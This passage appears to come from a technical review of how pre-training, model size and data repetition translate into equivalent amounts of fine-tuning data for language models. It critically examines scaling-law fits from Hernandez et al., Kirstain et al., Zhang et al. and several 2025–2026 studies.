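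The runs do support a more modest estimate than 7.6 million. Qwen3 took 1,922 steps to reach a score of 8.76, which the new model had passed by step 30, so Qwen3 needed at least 64 times as many steps to reach that score. This estimate doesn't depend on a fitted line, and a reader could check it. The runs don't support any figure at a score of 43.37.

There are several reasons to be cautious even about the modest version. Cai and colleagues tested their own model and chose the fine-tuning data and tests themselves. The points on each line come from a single run, so the early ones have the learning-rate problem described above. The slopes are reported without uncertainty intervals. The horizontal axis counts training steps of a fixed size, which can stand in for examples only if the model never sees the same example twice.

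The new model had also been trained on this kind of task before fine-tuning. Its pre-training data included about 1.1 million records, totaling more than 100 billion tokens, of AI agents working through real changes to software projects. Some of its lead on SWE-bench Pro may therefore come from this earlier task data, which a count of fine-tuning steps leaves out. Whether that makes it a better model or a model with more examples is partly a matter of definition, but a rival deciding what data to collect would want to know where the lead came from.

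The way a model is tested is another source of error. Cai and colleagues tested one model on the same material in several standard ways, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, and got different scores. On HumanEval, a programming test, the method that gave the highest score changed as pre-training went on. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the format required for scoring. The first few hundred fine-tuning examples may then mainly teach it the format, making the learning curve steep for reasons that have little to do with the task.

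Small tests make these problems worse. AIME, a mathematics competition that many laboratories use as a test, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model gains 3.3 points with each tenfold increase in data, one lucky answer raises its score as much as training on ten times as many examples. Sampling many answers to each question reduces the effect of lucky answers, but not the effect of which 30 questions the organisers chose.

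### Whether an example is a fixed unit

All these calculations treat examples as interchangeable, like kilograms. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions gives reason to doubt that. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a fixed amount of training is better spent on many examples seen once or on a few seen many times. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

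They built nested subsets of 200 to 51,200 worked solutions and fine-tuned three base models on them. Each combination of subset and number of passes had its own run and learning-rate schedule. The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The number of training updates is 51,200 in every row.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
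|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored more than twice as high with 1,600 examples seen 32 times each as with 51,200 seen once. The two runs would be at the same place on the horizontal axis of a chart that counts training steps, as in *No Second Run*, but a factor of 32 apart on one that counts distinct examples, with the higher-scoring run on the left.

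The number of passes also changes the comparison between models. Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-4B by 6.6 points after one pass, by 4.3 after eight and by 18 after 128, because the smaller model memorises its training set sooner and then gets worse. An experimenter who trains both models for the same number of passes therefore still affects the size of the lead by choosing that number. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the single-pass runs, which should have favoured those runs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage of repetition.

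Some of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B finished 24 per cent of its answers within the length limit after one pass and 89 per cent after 32 passes. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct ones, and on GPQA it worked better, scoring 29.3 per cent against 23.4 per cent after 16 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem. If they are right, counting examples here measures how much prompting a model needs to show what it gained in pre-training, which is different from how fast it learns.

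Calculating the number from loss instead of accuracy doesn't make it more reliable. As the models made more passes over the training data, their prediction error on held-out solutions rose while their accuracy on the tests improved. A data-equivalent calculated from loss would have ranked the runs in nearly the opposite order from one calculated from accuracy.

Additional examples can still help. In a further experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions written by other models, and the gain from more examples depended on which model wrote them. With the number of passes held at 16, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 per cent when the solutions came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but produced no measurable gain (20.6 to 20.8 per cent) when they came from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

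The value of an example also depends on which model receives it. *OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, 2025) fine-tuned three base models on more than 120 public datasets, using standard settings, and ranked the datasets by how well the resulting models did. It then compared the rankings for Qwen2.5-7B and its successor, Qwen3-8B, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

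In mathematics the correlation was 0.902. Datasets that were good for the older model were almost always good for the newer one, so a statement like "the older model needs three times as many of these examples" has a fairly stable meaning. The correlation was 0.354 for science and 0.281 for code. For general instruction data it was −0.323, meaning that the datasets that worked best for the older model tended to work worse for the newer one. The OpenDataArena Team think that Qwen3 had already learned what those datasets teach. On such data, a multiplier between the two models could be large, small or reversed, depending on which dataset the experimenter picked.

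The negative correlation may overstate the disagreement between the two models' rankings. The OpenDataArena Team limited this analysis to datasets that ranked in the top 50. If a place in either model's top 50 was enough, as their wording suggests, the selection removed datasets that did badly on both models, which by itself lowers the correlation. Scores in the general category were also close together, so small random differences in training could reorder them. The contrast with mathematics is too large to dismiss because of these effects, but the exact correlation deserves little weight.

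LIMO, a very small collection of carefully chosen mathematical solutions, had opposite effects on different models. It ranks among the most efficient datasets in the study by points gained per example, but fine-tuning the weaker Llama3.1-8B on it lowered that model's mathematics score. Llama's learning curve on such examples falls at first, and it can't give a data-equivalent until it rises again.

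Counting tokens instead of examples would help with some of this, since a labelled complaint may have 50 tokens while the software records in *No Second Run* average about 91,000. But the value of length also varies by subject. Across the datasets that the OpenDataArena Team examined, longer answers correlated with better results in mathematics (0.81) and slightly worse results in code (−0.29).

Public datasets also overlap. The OpenDataArena Team traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found the same sources repeatedly. Some datasets also contained test questions: one mathematics dataset included the Omni-MATH test, and one programming dataset included LiveCodeBench. If an experimenter draws nested subsets from a dataset that contains test questions, each larger subset includes more of them. Both learning curves then rise too steeply, and the model that memorises better appears to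 learn faster.

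## Pre-training counted as extra task data

The base model 801-30B-A3B was already trained on software repair during pre-training, so it was hard to tell what its lead over Qwen3 consisted of. This problem doesn't arise if the weaker model starts with no training. If model B is a network with random weights and model A is the same network after pre-training, then the extra task data B needs to match A, called the effective data transferred, measures the whole benefit of pre-training.

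In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) defined a measure of pre-training's benefit as an equivalent amount of extra task data and fitted a formula to it. Later researchers have used both the measure and the formula, and some have found settings where the formula does not hold.

### The Python experiment

The task was to predict Python code one token at a time, so the task data were ordinary program files, measured in characters, and needed no labels. Hernandez and colleagues trained some transformers on Python alone, starting from random weights. They pre-trained others on English text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and the rest on half English text and half code in other programming languages, chiefly C, Java and JavaScript. They then fine-tuned both pre-trained groups on Python. Model sizes and Python dataset sizes each spanned four orders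 of magnitude, and each run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

Suppose a pre-trained network reaches some loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. An untrained network of the same size reaches that loss after D_E characters. The effective data transferred is the difference:

D_T = D_E − D_F

The data multiplier is D_E/D_F, where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and D_E is the amount of data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss if trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues plotted an example in which they fine-tuned a 40-million-parameter network, pre-trained on text, on 300,000 characters of Python. Pre-training was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times that much extra Python data (D_T), or about 300 million characters.

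Web text contains some Python, so part of this benefit could come from training on the task itself. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pre-training text. If the Python already in the text explained the whole benefit, doubling it should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English.

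The check is good but not conclusive. The added Python increased the effective data by about 3.5 times its own length, so Python seems to be worth more when it is mixed with English. If so, a hidden share of Python well below 0.3 per cent could have contributed a lot.

### The fitted law

For scarce task data, one formula described the results:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The fitted values were:

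| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent β was the same for both kinds of pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues inferred that β depends only on the network design and the target task, though two kinds of pre-training are weak evidence for this. They interpreted α as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the task, with a smaller α meaning closer.

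If α were zero, pre-training would be equivalent to adding a fixed number of characters to the fine-tuning dataset. If α were one, it would be equivalent to multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. Both fitted values are much nearer to zero. Pre-training does multiply the fine-tuning dataset, as Hernandez and colleagues describe, but the multiplier shrinks as the dataset grows.

The formula applies only in the low-data regime, where scarce task data limits performance. Hernandez and colleagues defined this regime as up to a tenth of D(N), the amount of Python at which a network of size N reaches a loss within about 1 per cent of what unlimited Python would give. They estimated D(N) from the points where their plotted curves met, using a 99 per cent criterion for untrained networks and 95 per cent for fine-tuned ones. They called this difference in criteria a judgment call, so the boundary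 is approximate.

The fit broke down above the boundary, less severely for the models pre-trained on text than for those pre-trained on text and code. With plentiful data, small pre-trained models did worse than those trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues called ossification.

The plotted example makes a convenient test of the formula. With N = 40 million and D_F = 300,000,

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

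That is about 475 times the fine-tuning set, compared with roughly 1,000 times in the plotted example. The formula is therefore off by a factor of about two at the point Hernandez and colleagues chose as their illustration. An error of that size is easy to overlook because they fitted the share of effective data that came from transfer, which is 99.8 per cent in one case and 99.9 per cent in the other. They used a stretched axis that separates such values, but a factor of two is still a small distance on a chart covering several orders of magnitude. The law is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

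### Why the multiplier falls

In the low-data regime D_T is much larger than D_F, so the multiplier is approximately

D_T/D_F = k · N^β / D_F^(1−α)

For the text-trained models, 1 − α is 0.82. Making the Python fine-tuning set ten times larger raises the transferred data by a factor of 1.5, so the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6. The table applies the formula to a 40-million-parameter network.

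| Python used for fine-tuning | Transferred from text | Ratio to Python used | Transferred from text and code | Ratio to Python used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,818 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 680 million | 227 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

As the Python dataset grows, pre-training is equivalent to a larger amount of extra Python data, but it matters less because that amount is a smaller share of the total data, real and equivalent combined. A figure such as "pre-training is worth 1,000 times the data" must therefore come from an experiment with very little data.

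The table also gives a rough idea of when a developer can do without pre-training. By the text-trained formula, a pre-trained 40-million-parameter network fine-tuned on 30 million characters performs like one trained from scratch on 356 million. That much Python is free to download, so pre-training saves little of value there. It would save nearly the whole budget if the task data were human judgments at several dollars each. Hernandez and colleagues mention people's preferences between summaries as an example of expensive data.

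### What ten times the model is worth

D_F and N both appear in the formula as powers, so an increase in one can substitute for an increase in the other. For the text-trained models, β is about twice α, so multiplying the fine-tuning data by C has about the same effect on D_T as multiplying the model size by √C. Hernandez and colleagues' rule is that a tenfold larger model is worth about 100 times the fine-tuning data.

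By the formula, a 400-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python has 342 million characters of effective data. A 40-million-parameter model with 30 million characters has nearly the same amount, 356 million. With the unrounded exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters is equivalent to a 129-fold increase in Python data, rather than a 100-fold increase.

The rate depends heavily on the pre-training data. For the models trained on text and code, α is 0.096, and making the model ten times larger has about the same effect as using 9,000 times as much fine-tuning data. These models benefit less from extra Python but no more from size (β is unchanged), so it takes far more Python to match the same increase in size.

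The rule has a limitation because each model's effective data is measured against a network of its own size. For the 400-million-parameter model, it is the amount of Python that a 400-million-parameter network trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. The smaller model is compared with a smaller network. Equal effective data therefore means equal loss only if the two networks trained from scratch perform equally well on the same data. Hernandez and colleagues found that they did in large parts of their results. When Python was scarce, making a network trained from scratch bigger did not reduce its loss.

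They also sketched a formula for the loss itself, by putting D_T in place of the dataset size in the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues:

L ≈ [ (N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D_T ]^(α_D)

N_C and D_C are constants, and α_N and α_D are the 2020 exponents for size and data. The first term in the brackets is the penalty for a small model, and the second is the penalty for scarce data. If the second term is much larger than the first, loss depends on D_T alone, and the rule about 10 and 100 applies to loss as well as to effective data. If model size is also a limit, the larger model has a further advantage that the rule leaves out.

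The same formula explains one of Hernandez and colleagues' main findings. With a fixed, small amount of Python, untrained networks stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained ones kept improving, but more slowly. A larger pre-trained network transfers more, so D_T keeps rising with N even when D_F is fixed. With the 2020 exponent of 0.095 for data, loss would fall as N^−0.036 (0.38 × 0.095), about half the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found when data was plentiful. This estimate is calculated from exponents measured on English. Hernandez and colleagues could not get the 2020 formula to fit their untrained Python models well, so the combined formula remains a proposal.

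### One lead, two prices

The comparisons so far have used an untrained network as the weaker model. A developer who is behind seldom has an untrained network, and more likely has a pre-trained model that is worse than the leader's. Hernandez and colleagues did not compare two pre-trained models, but their fitted coefficients from 2021 make it possible to do so. The figures below are calculated from those coefficients.

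If two 40-million-parameter models, one pre-trained on text and code and the other on text alone, are fine-tuned on the same 300,000 characters of Python, the code-trained model has about 546 million characters of effective data and the text-trained model about 143 million. An untrained network would therefore need about 3.8 times as much data to match the code-trained model as to match the text-trained one.

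Now ask how much Python the text-trained model would itself need to catch up. Both models are the same size, so the same untrained network is the standard for both, and they have equal loss when their effective data is equal. The text-trained model draws level at the D_F that satisfies

D_F + 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 = 546 million

The solution is about 124 million characters, roughly 415 times the original 300,000. The same lead is therefore a factor of 3.8 or 415, depending on which model's examples one counts.

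The two factors differ so much because the text-trained model already has the equivalent of 142 million characters that it did not get from fine-tuning. Multiplying its effective data by 3.8 means adding about 403 million characters, which is far more than the initial 300,000 characters of real Python. At first each new character of fine-tuning data adds about 86 characters of effective data, but by the end it adds only 1.6.

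The order reverses if we measure the lead in extra characters instead of as a ratio. The lead is then 403 million characters for an untrained network and 124 million for the text-trained model. The text-trained model needs fewer characters to close the gap, but that number is very large relative to what it has already used.

These figures need checking against the low-data limit. The starting point of 300,000 characters is presumably well inside it. The catching-up point of 124 million is inside only if D(N) for a 40-million-parameter network is at least 1.24 billion characters. Hernandez and colleagues give D(N) as a graph with a noisy fit. They also report that their 1-million-parameter models did better without pre-training when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. A network 40 times larger can use more data, but 124 million may well be close to its low-data limit. At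 that point the transferred data is only 3.4 times the fine-tuning data, whereas in the low-data regime it should be much larger.

So 415 is a rough figure. If pre-training on text no longer helped by then but did no harm, the text-trained model would need the full 546 million characters, or about 1,800 times its original set. The 3.8 is also uncertain, since the formula missed the plotted example by a factor of two, and the true value might be nearer 2 or 8. Neither uncertainty is large enough to close the gap between the two figures.

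The larger factor is relevant to a rival deciding what to collect, because the rival will fine-tune the model it has. The smaller factor applies to a network that nobody intends to use. Any published data-equivalent therefore needs a named reference model. Kotha and Liang, for instance, measure every training method against one fixed reference method.

The code-trained model's lead also shrinks as both models get more Python. On these fits, the ratio of their transferred data is 11 × D_F^(−0.084), which is 3.8 at 300,000 characters and 2.8 at 10 million. Making both models larger would not change the ratio, because the fits have the same β.

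### Stretching the law to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues used the formula to ask why large models can do new tasks with few examples or none. The formula gives zero transfer at every model size when D_F = 0, so they set D_F to one character. For a text-trained model the size of GPT-3, the formula then gave the equivalent of training from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. Pre-training on both text and code raised this to 4.1 billion.

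They then supposed that a user supplies 300 characters of examples, which would multiply the effective data by 2.8 for the text-trained model (300^0.18) and by 1.7 for the code-trained one. They thought it made sense that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with a few examples than with none. They were surprised that code had not helped more. Before the experiments, they had guessed that making half the pre-training data code would increase the effective data by more than ten times when the model has a few examples, but they estimated an increase closer to seven times.

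They rightly called the exercise speculative, and the 370 million is at best a guess at the order of magnitude. The calculation extrapolates the formula up by two orders of magnitude in model size and down by five in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

Some of the limits they listed also affect the main results. They took their training settings from earlier work on English and adjusted them little for Python or for fine-tuning. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned rise over the first 3,000 steps. The smallest dataset had 100,000 tokens, while a single batch (the data behind one update of the weights) held about 524,000, so each update covered the whole dataset about five times. The largest multipliers come from these small datasets, where training was least like normal practice.

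They had also tested only transformers, Python, and next-token prediction. They said they did not know whether the law would hold for other pairs of data, or for tasks with labels, such as sorting complaints.

### From English to German, Spanish and Chinese

Within months, Christina Kim of OpenAI's Scholars programme studied other pairs. She pre-trained six transformers, from 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text. She then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish and Chinese, and trained networks of the same sizes from scratch on each language.

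Here too, pre-training was worth more data in larger models, and its share of the effective data fell as the fine-tuning set grew. With a 16-million-parameter model and 8,000 tokens of the new language, pre-training on English helped most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese. The advantage disappeared by about 10 million tokens in Chinese but lasted to about 100 million in Spanish.

Kim attributed the order to how closely the languages are related to English, which is plausible, but her experiment couldn't isolate that effect. Her tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was built for English and breaks Chinese into many small pieces. Her Chinese text also came from a question-and-answer collection, while the text in the other two languages came from general web pages. She warned that the results might depend on the datasets as much as on the languages.

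*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports part of her explanation. It reports 774 training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, the study compared how many tokens a model trained on both and a model trained on one needed to reach the same loss. A score of zero means that the second language neither helps nor hurts, and a negative score means that it hurts. Pairs that share a writing system averaged −0.23 and pairs that do not averaged −0.39, so adding a language hurt less when the two shared a script. The benefit was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much the other helped it (the correlation was −0.11). This agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' view that closeness has a direction.

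Longpre and colleagues also looked for the point at which pre-training stops helping. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model on one language at a time and compared it with models trained on that language from scratch. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, at which point the effective data transferred is zero.

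These crossings come thousands of times later than Kim's, but the two results are hardly comparable, because Longpre and colleagues used far larger models whose multilingual pre-training had already included each target language. Their results do agree with the 2021 law on the effect of model size. The computation needed to reach the crossing grew as model size to the power of 1.65. Since computation is proportional to size times tokens, the number of tokens grew as size to the power of 0.65, so a model ten times larger keeps its advantage for about 4.5 times as many tokens.

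### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pre-training, so the fitted constants include its effect. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) varied that amount in a study of more than 450 runs. Some of their models trained on web text and then on code or mathematics. The best-fitting formula included an interaction between the two stages, in which longer training on web text reduced the rate at which later data lowered the loss. A formula that added separate contributions from the two stages had an error 2.5 times as large for code and 4.3 times as large for mathematics. The 2021 values of k and α therefore probably apply only to one amount of pre-training and one pair of datasets, and a developer who pre-trains for longer would have to fit them again.

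*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea to choose how much of each kind of material to put into a fine-tuning set. For each subject, it adds the subject's own data to an amount transferred from all the others, which it models as a power of the quantity of other data. Unlike in the 2021 law from Hernandez and colleagues, the transferred amount doesn't depend on model size or the task's own data. The coefficients of the two formulas therefore can't be compared, even though both use the same name for this amount.

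The definition of effective data transferred can fail when the pre-training and target tasks are very different. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5, a family of language models from Google, to forecast time series, sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures. They compared models of 60 million, 220 million and 770 million parameters with untrained networks of the same design. The untrained networks stopped improving while the pre-trained ones continued, so the effective data transferred had no finite value below the loss at which the untrained network levelled off. In the Python experiment, by contrast, untrained networks had always matched the pre-trained ones when given enough task data.

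This is the case where the weaker model has a floor it cannot get below. Both networks have the same size and design, so the one without pre-training could in principle hold the same weights as the pre-trained one. Its floor must therefore come from the training process failing to find those weights from a random start, not from a shortage of capacity. Better training might lower the floor, although Riachi and colleagues tried a range of settings on the 220-million-parameter model and pre-training stayed ahead in most of them. The plateau also comes from a training curve, which is weaker evidence than a learning curve about what a network without pre-training could do with more data.

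A better language model was not always a better starting point. Flan-T5, which is T5 trained further to follow instructions, outperforms the original on language tasks. On time series it did worse than the original throughout. It also did worse than random weights for the first 6 million tokens, so its effective data transferred was negative over that range.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) tested the formula most directly in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, where they fitted the same equation to transformers that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They pre-trained the models to recognise six diagnoses in 2.3 million recordings, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks. Pre-training reduced the data needed on all six of those tasks, so the basic effect carried over to labelled medical data, but the equation's coefficients did not.

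| | Exponent on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Python, from text (2021) | 0.18 |
| Python, from text and code (2021) | 0.096 |
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.42 |
| CPSC2018 (standard diagnoses) | 1.78 |
| PTB-XL (heart rhythm) | 1.85 |
| CSN (standard diagnoses) | 2.59 |

An exponent above one means the multiplier rises with more fine-tuning data. With an exponent of 2.59, ten times the data would multiply the transferred amount by nearly 400, which cannot continue for long. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues took a small α as a sign that the pre-training data is close to the task, but Li and colleagues found the largest values on the tasks closest to pre-training and the smallest on the most distant.

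One possible cause is the shape of the untrained models' curves. If a curve is levelling off, it inflates the data-equivalent, and a power law fitted to that stretch will have a large exponent. Li and colleagues also took their data points from smoothed curves and reported no uncertainty for the exponents, so the exact values are not very reliable.

The exponent on model size was negative for all six tasks, meaning that pre-training saved proportionally more data in smaller models. The fit used only models pre-trained on labelled diagnoses. In the same study, such models were limited more by the amount of pre-training data than by their size, so a larger model may have had little more to transfer. A hospital that relied on the 2021 rule and bought a model ten times larger to save on labelling would have expected the equivalent of 100 times the data, but might have saved less than before.

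## How many labelled examples a larger model is worth

The law Hernandez and colleagues fitted compares a pre-trained network with an untrained one. A hospital choosing between a small pre-trained model and a large one needs to know how many more labelled examples the small model would need to match the large one. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for four sizes of Google's T5 on 12 language tasks in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*.

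### Four times the data for four times the model

The models had 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned each on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 labelled examples. Each dataset size was four times the previous one, and each model was three to four times the size of the previous one. They drew five samples at each dataset size and tried eight combinations of training settings on each sample, training 7,680 models in total. They held out a quarter of each sample as validation data for choosing the settings, so a model with "32 examples" was trained on 24.

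Nine of the tasks had a closed format, meaning that the answer, or the material for it, is in the input or a short fixed list. These included classification, multiple choice, and extractive question answering, in which the model finds the answer in a passage. On these tasks, more data and a larger model both helped, and the 800-million-parameter model with four times the data usually did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter one. Of the 27 such comparisons, the smaller model was ahead in 12 and within three points in another 10. The clearest exception was ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, where the smaller model trailed by 4 to 7 points every time.

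Interpolating between the smaller model's scores on a logarithmic axis gives its data multiplier for five of the tasks:

| Task | To match the 3B model's 32 examples | To match its 128 | To match its 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 3.8 | 5.1 | more than 4 |
| SQuAD 2 (finding answers in a passage) | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| DROP (passage questions, many with arithmetic) | 12 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
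| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 2.5 | 4.3 | more than 4 |
| ARC-Easy (multiple choice) | 9.5 | 15 | more than 4 |

"More than 4" means that the smaller model had not caught up by 2,048 examples, where the experiment stopped. Each score averages only five samples, so differences between neighbouring cells may be noise. On most of these tasks, the smaller model needs roughly four or five times as many examples to match the larger one. The 2021 rule, that a model ten times larger is worth 100 times the data, would suggest a much higher factor of 14 for this pair.

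Labelling enough extra examples to make up such a factor can take little time. Kirstain and colleagues note that the people who labelled the original SQuAD dataset took about a minute per question, or 480 questions in a working day. At that pace, going from 128 examples to 512 would take less than a working day.

They also compared the 800-million-parameter model with the published scores of GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger:

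| Task | 32 examples | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD 2 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Natural Questions (no passage) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

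Adding 96 examples raised the small model's score on BoolQ from 65.0 to 77.0 per cent, almost level with GPT-3. But GPT-3 had at most 64 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. It would probably have scored higher if fine-tuned on the same 128 examples as the small model, so the 96 examples make up for GPT-3's size only when the user can't fine-tune GPT-3. Most people were in that position in 2021, when they could use such models only through an online service.

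### Questions that more examples did not help with

The last two rows of that table cover open questions, which the model must answer from memory, without a passage or a list of options. On TriviaQA, the small model's score fell from 12.0 to 10.7 per cent when it had 64 times as much data. Larger models did help. With 32 examples each, the three larger T5 models scored 10.3, 17.7 and 26.2 on F1, a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. The 800-million-parameter model never scored above 18.7 on F1 with any amount of data, so the experiment gives no data multiplier between it and the 3-billion-parameter model.

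To compare the two effects on every task, Kirstain and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula in which x_m and x_d number the four model sizes and the four dataset sizes from 1 to 4:

score = α_m·x_m + α_d·x_d + b

They reported the share of the improvement due to model size, I_m = |α_m| / (|α_m| + |α_d|). Most of the closed tasks had values between 0.4 and 0.7, and all the open ones had values of 0.9 or more. Because each data step is a factor of four, one step up in model size is worth a data multiplier of

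4^(I_m / (1 − I_m))

when both coefficients are positive. That is 2.5 at a share of 0.4 and 25 at 0.7. At 0.9 it is about 262,000, a number produced by dividing by a slope close to zero, and nobody should plan a labelling budget around it.

The open and closed tasks came from different datasets, so something other than format could have caused the contrast. Kirstain and colleagues therefore removed the answer options from the input in three multiple-choice datasets. They still took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the only difference was whether the input included the options. When it didn't, extra training examples stopped helping much.

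They also made the opposite change, using questions from Natural Questions whose answers are names or similar items. All three versions below use F1:

| Format | 800M model, 32 examples | 800M model, 2,048 examples | 3B model, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 64.6 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
| Multiple choice | 55.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Open | 9.6 | 11.8 | 14.7 |

The smaller model needs roughly 23 times as many labelled examples in the extractive format, and 11 times as many in multiple choice, to match the larger model's performance with 32. In the open format, 64 times as many are not enough. The models are the same in all three formats, so a data multiplier applies only to a task in a particular format, and changing the format can remove it.

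Kirstain and colleagues conjecture that a model can learn strategies from examples that transfer to other questions, but not the facts those questions require. In their example, a model asked to choose the capital of Micronesia from Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others, and it can learn to do this from a small training set. Without the options, it has to know that the answer is Palikir, which it can't learn from training questions about other countries.

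The format experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't directly show what the models learned, because removing the options also makes a question harder whatever the model's strategy. The conjecture gets some further support from the open version of the name questions, where performance did improve slightly with more data. Kirstain and colleagues traced the improvement to training examples that happened to contain the tested answers. In the 2,048-example training sets, 11.7 per cent of the test answers also appeared, compared with 8.5 per cent for the original dataset.

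If the conjecture is right, a developer can sometimes work around a small model's lack of knowledge by building a system that searches a document collection and then reads the result. This turns an open question into a closed one, where a few hundred labelled examples can make up for the model's smaller size.

### The exchange rate in a fitted law

Kirstain and colleagues studied small labelled datasets. Zhang and colleagues used much larger ones, with up to 25 million sentence pairs for English–Chinese translation, 4.5 million for English–German, and 900,000 articles for summarisation. Their models had 1 to 16 billion parameters.

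In a scaling formula that multiplies the size and data terms, making a model k times larger has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor of k^(α/β), where α is the exponent on model size and β the exponent on data. This factor can be large because size helps a lot or because data helps very little.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the exponents for three fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and trains small matrices added to them. Prompt tuning also freezes the weights and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before each input. The last column of the table, calculated from their exponents, shows how much more data a model would need to match one twice its size.

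| Task | Method | α (size) | β (data) | Multiplier for twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 |
| | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 |
| | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.051 | 230 |
| English–Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4 |
| | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 |
| | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.015 | 4.2 million |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8 |
| | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.030 | 13 |
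| | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.025 | 16 |

With full fine-tuning, doubling the model's size is worth between 5 and 11 times the data. For the two methods that freeze the model's weights, the multiple is larger and varies much more, although their size exponents are no higher. On English–Chinese, for example, switching from full fine-tuning to prompt tuning barely changes the size exponent α, from 0.34 to 0.33, but cuts the data exponent β from 0.14 to 0.015. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with frozen weights has to rely on what it learned in pre-training, so extra task examples help it little.

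The figure of 4.2 million is not a usable estimate. The prompt-tuning runs covered only 8,000 to 100,000 examples, a 12.5-fold range, and the fit on this task also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's performance poorly. Zhang and colleagues attributed the poor prediction partly to having only four smaller models to fit and partly to unstable pre-training of the 16-billion-parameter Chinese model. Of the nine multipliers, only the three for full fine-tuning lie within the range of dataset sizes they tested. Even those three can't be extrapolated far, because for a model ten times larger the same exponents give multipliers of about 270 to 2,900, which no comparison in the study could check.

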